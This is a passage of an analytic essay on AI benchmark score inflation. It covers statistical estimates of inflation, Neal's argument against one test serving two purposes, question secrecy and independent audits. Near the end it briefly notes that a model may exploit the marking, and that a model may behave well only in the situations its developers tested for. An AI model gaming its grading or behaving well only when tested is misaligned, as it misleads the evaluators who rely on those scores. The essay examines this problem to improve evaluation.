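This estimate is rough because each score depends on which questions the evaluator happened to choose. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions right, the variance of its score is *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*. The variances of the four scores add up:

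0.00045 + 0.00240 + 0.00120 + 0.00250 = 0.00655

The square root of this is 0.081, or 8.1 points, so a 95 percent interval extends about 16 points (1.96 × 8.1) in each direction. The inflation could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. The evaluator can be fairly confident that there is some inflation, but can't tell whether it is minor or explains the tuned model's entire lead.

More questions narrow the interval, as the table shows for the same four percentages.

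| Routine questions | Audit questions | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 20 ± 16 points |
| 200 | 400 | 20 ± 11 points |
| 800 | 400 | 20 ± 8 points |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 20 ± 5 points |

With the original numbers, the audit scores contribute about three-quarters of the variance, so it makes sense to add audit questions first. Halving the interval requires four times as many questions of both kinds. The questions also have to be separate problems, because a hundred variations on one template provide much less information. If both models answer the same questions, the interval may be somewhat narrower than the formula gives, since an unusually hard set will lower both models' scores.

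The calculation assumes that, without tuning, both models' scores would drop by the same amount on the audit questions. If this is false, adding more questions can't fix the estimate. Suppose the reference model was also trained on many questions like the routine ones, and this accounts for 6 points of its 10-point gap. Then the audit questions are only 4 points harder, and the tuned model's inflation is 26 points. The best reference is a copy of the same model from just before the developer tuned it for the benchmark, but usually only the developer has one. Outsiders can try several reference models and see how much the estimate changes.

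Subtracting percentages can also mislead when scores are close to 100. If the tuned model had scored 95 percent on the audit questions, adding 10 points would predict an impossible 105 percent on the routine ones. Working with odds avoids this problem. The reference model's odds of a right answer are 60 to 40 on routine questions and 50 to 50 on audit questions, so its odds are 1.5 times as high on the routine ones. Applying the same ratio to the tuned model's original audit score of 60 percent predicts a routine score of 69 percent, so the estimated inflation is 21 points. The two methods nearly agree here, but an evaluator should check whether they do in other cases.

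How much agreement an evaluator demands between routine and audit results also matters. After No Child Left Behind, an official panel decided that "any amount of growth" on the national assessment should be enough to confirm gains on state tests. Koretz and Béguin criticise this standard for treating differences between the tests, such as format, as excuses for different results. By the panel's standard, the tuned model's 10-point lead on the audit questions would confirm its 30-point lead on the routine ones.

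### Should one test both reward and measure?

Governments often use the same test to measure what pupils know and to reward or penalise schools. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, argues that no single test can do both well, because the features that make scores comparable from year to year also make the test predictable.

If a city gives its fifth-graders an entirely new test each year and the average score rises, the pupils may know more or the new test may be easier. To tell the difference, test writers need questions whose difficulty they already know, so they repeat some from the previous year or try out new ones on pupils beforehand. In many testing systems, at least 20 percent of the questions come from the previous year's test. Test writers also choose repeated questions that represent the whole test, which makes an old test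 an excellent guide to the next one. Even the new questions tend to resemble old ones, because writers learn which formats perform well in trials and write more of them.

Neal's main example is the American exam for certified public accountants. Between 2005 and 2010, the pass rate on its regulation section rose by nearly a quarter, from just over 40 percent to more than half, although neither the content nor the format changed much. In 2011 the exam's computer format changed but this section's content did not change significantly, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth that year. It partly recovered in 2012. The institute that runs the exam said the passing standard had stayed constant throughout.

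Neal thinks that preparation companies had learned how to coach candidates for the old format and had to start again with the new one. Part of the fall may instead have happened because the unfamiliar format made the 2011 scores too low. Either way, the pass rate was a poor measure of changes in what candidates knew about regulation.

Coaching may do little harm when a test's only purpose is to choose among candidates. If nearly everyone taking an accounting exam takes similar courses, the best accountants will probably still get the best scores. Schools are different because their tests are supposed to encourage good teaching, and coaching uses up lesson time every year. AI benchmarks serve both purposes, since customers use them to choose a model and developers use them to decide what to improve.

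Neal proposes two tests. A conventional test with no consequences would measure progress. A separate test, with new and varied questions every year, would determine the rewards. The second test wouldn't need a common scale across years. Officials could group pupils who started at a similar level, rank them at the end, and reward the schools whose pupils had moved ahead of others in their group.

The AI counterpart would be a public competition with new kinds of tasks in each round, alongside a private test that outside evaluators use to track progress. Safety evaluations also need a fixed standard, because the model ranked safest of five may still be too dangerous to release.

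AI evaluators can avoid part of Neal's problem. They can give this year's questions to last year's model if its developer has kept the weights, whereas a school can't bring back last year's fifth-graders as they were. If the old model scores 55 percent and the new one 70, easier questions can't explain the difference. Evaluators can therefore measure progress with entirely new questions, though the comparison is unfair if the questions require knowledge of events after the old model's training ended.

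A private second test would still be useful, because developers will prepare for any test that affects sales, however often the questions change. The private test will work only as long as developers have little reason to care about the result. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (2026) describes even the national assessment in American schools as low-stakes but not no-stakes. If customers come to trust a private AI test more than the public ones, developers will start to prepare for it too.

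### Who should hold the questions?

Keeping questions secret makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but they can still train it on similar tasks. Neal doubts that test writers can keep even their guidelines secret when a lot depends on the scores, because people work them out from past tests. Many models also run only on their developers' computers, so an evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer may be able to keep a copy.

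Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Engineers discovered the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified by examining its tasks. If a private test had the same faults, a developer whose model failed unfairly would have no way to prove it. Evaluators could reduce this problem by letting a second independent team inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing the questions once they are no longer used.

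Another approach is to make leaks less useful. The forum post *Learned helplessness about "teaching to the test"* describes a university entrance exam held over several days, in which answers from the early sessions reached later candidates. Its author asked teachers for more questions than usual and used a program to assemble four new versions for each day, with randomly chosen questions and shuffled answer options, so memorising a string of letters no longer helped. The university returned to its old system the next year, although the author reports that the new one had been less work to mark.

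New questions are expensive. If each one costs $100 to write and check, 300 questions would cost $30,000, and the 1,200 needed to halve the width of the interval around the inflation estimate would cost $120,000. Evaluators will also have to replace many of the questions after a few uses. A small organisation might do better to spend its money on audit questions for an existing benchmark than to build a complete private benchmark.

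These choices matter more when a law or formal agreement requires developers to hire outside auditors. If a bad result can delay a product, the audit becomes a high-stakes test. If the rules named particular benchmarks, developers would know exactly what to prepare for, as teachers in New York did from the recurring questions. The rules would work better if they specified the claims an auditor must check and let the auditor choose new tests without notice.

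Auditors also need to be independent. The forum post points out that teachers who write their own pupils' exams can improve the results by making the exams easier. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can similarly improve its results by avoiding demanding auditors.

### Is a good enough test worth teaching to?

The forum post argues that people give up on testing too easily, and that bad tests should be replaced with better ones. It proposes drawing questions at random from everything pupils are supposed to learn, as Hanushek does, and grouping them by difficulty so that no year gets an unusually easy test.

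This works for the multiplication table because everyone agrees on what belongs in it, and a short written test can sample all of it. People who replied to the post raised harder cases, such as playing music or holding a conversation in Spanish, which require a skilled examiner to spend time with each pupil. One commenter pointed out that people often disagree about what a course should teach.

Neal raises a further problem with Hanushek's bank of questions. If the writers follow strict guidelines and keep only questions that do well in trials, teachers will eventually learn to coach pupils for the resulting style of question, however large the bank is. Neal suggests giving writers much more freedom and not trying the questions out in advance. Individual pupils' scores would be less reliable, but an average over many pupils could still be reliable enough for judging schools.

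A bank of 100,000 questions is too large for a pupil to memorise, but a developer can train a model on all the answers. A test worth training for therefore has to keep producing new problems that differ in more than names and numbers. The marking also has to reward what people want, or training will teach the model to exploit the marking.

On some tests, a developer can hardly raise a model's score without improving the skill being tested. Proving new theorems is an example, because a computer can check each proof and there is no published answer to copy. For most office work, nobody can list the whole domain or check every result automatically, so evaluators will still need audit questions and trials on real jobs. The case for letting developers train for the test is weakest for safety tests, because a model can learn to behave well in every kind of situation its developers thought to include,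 and people most need to know what it will do in the others.
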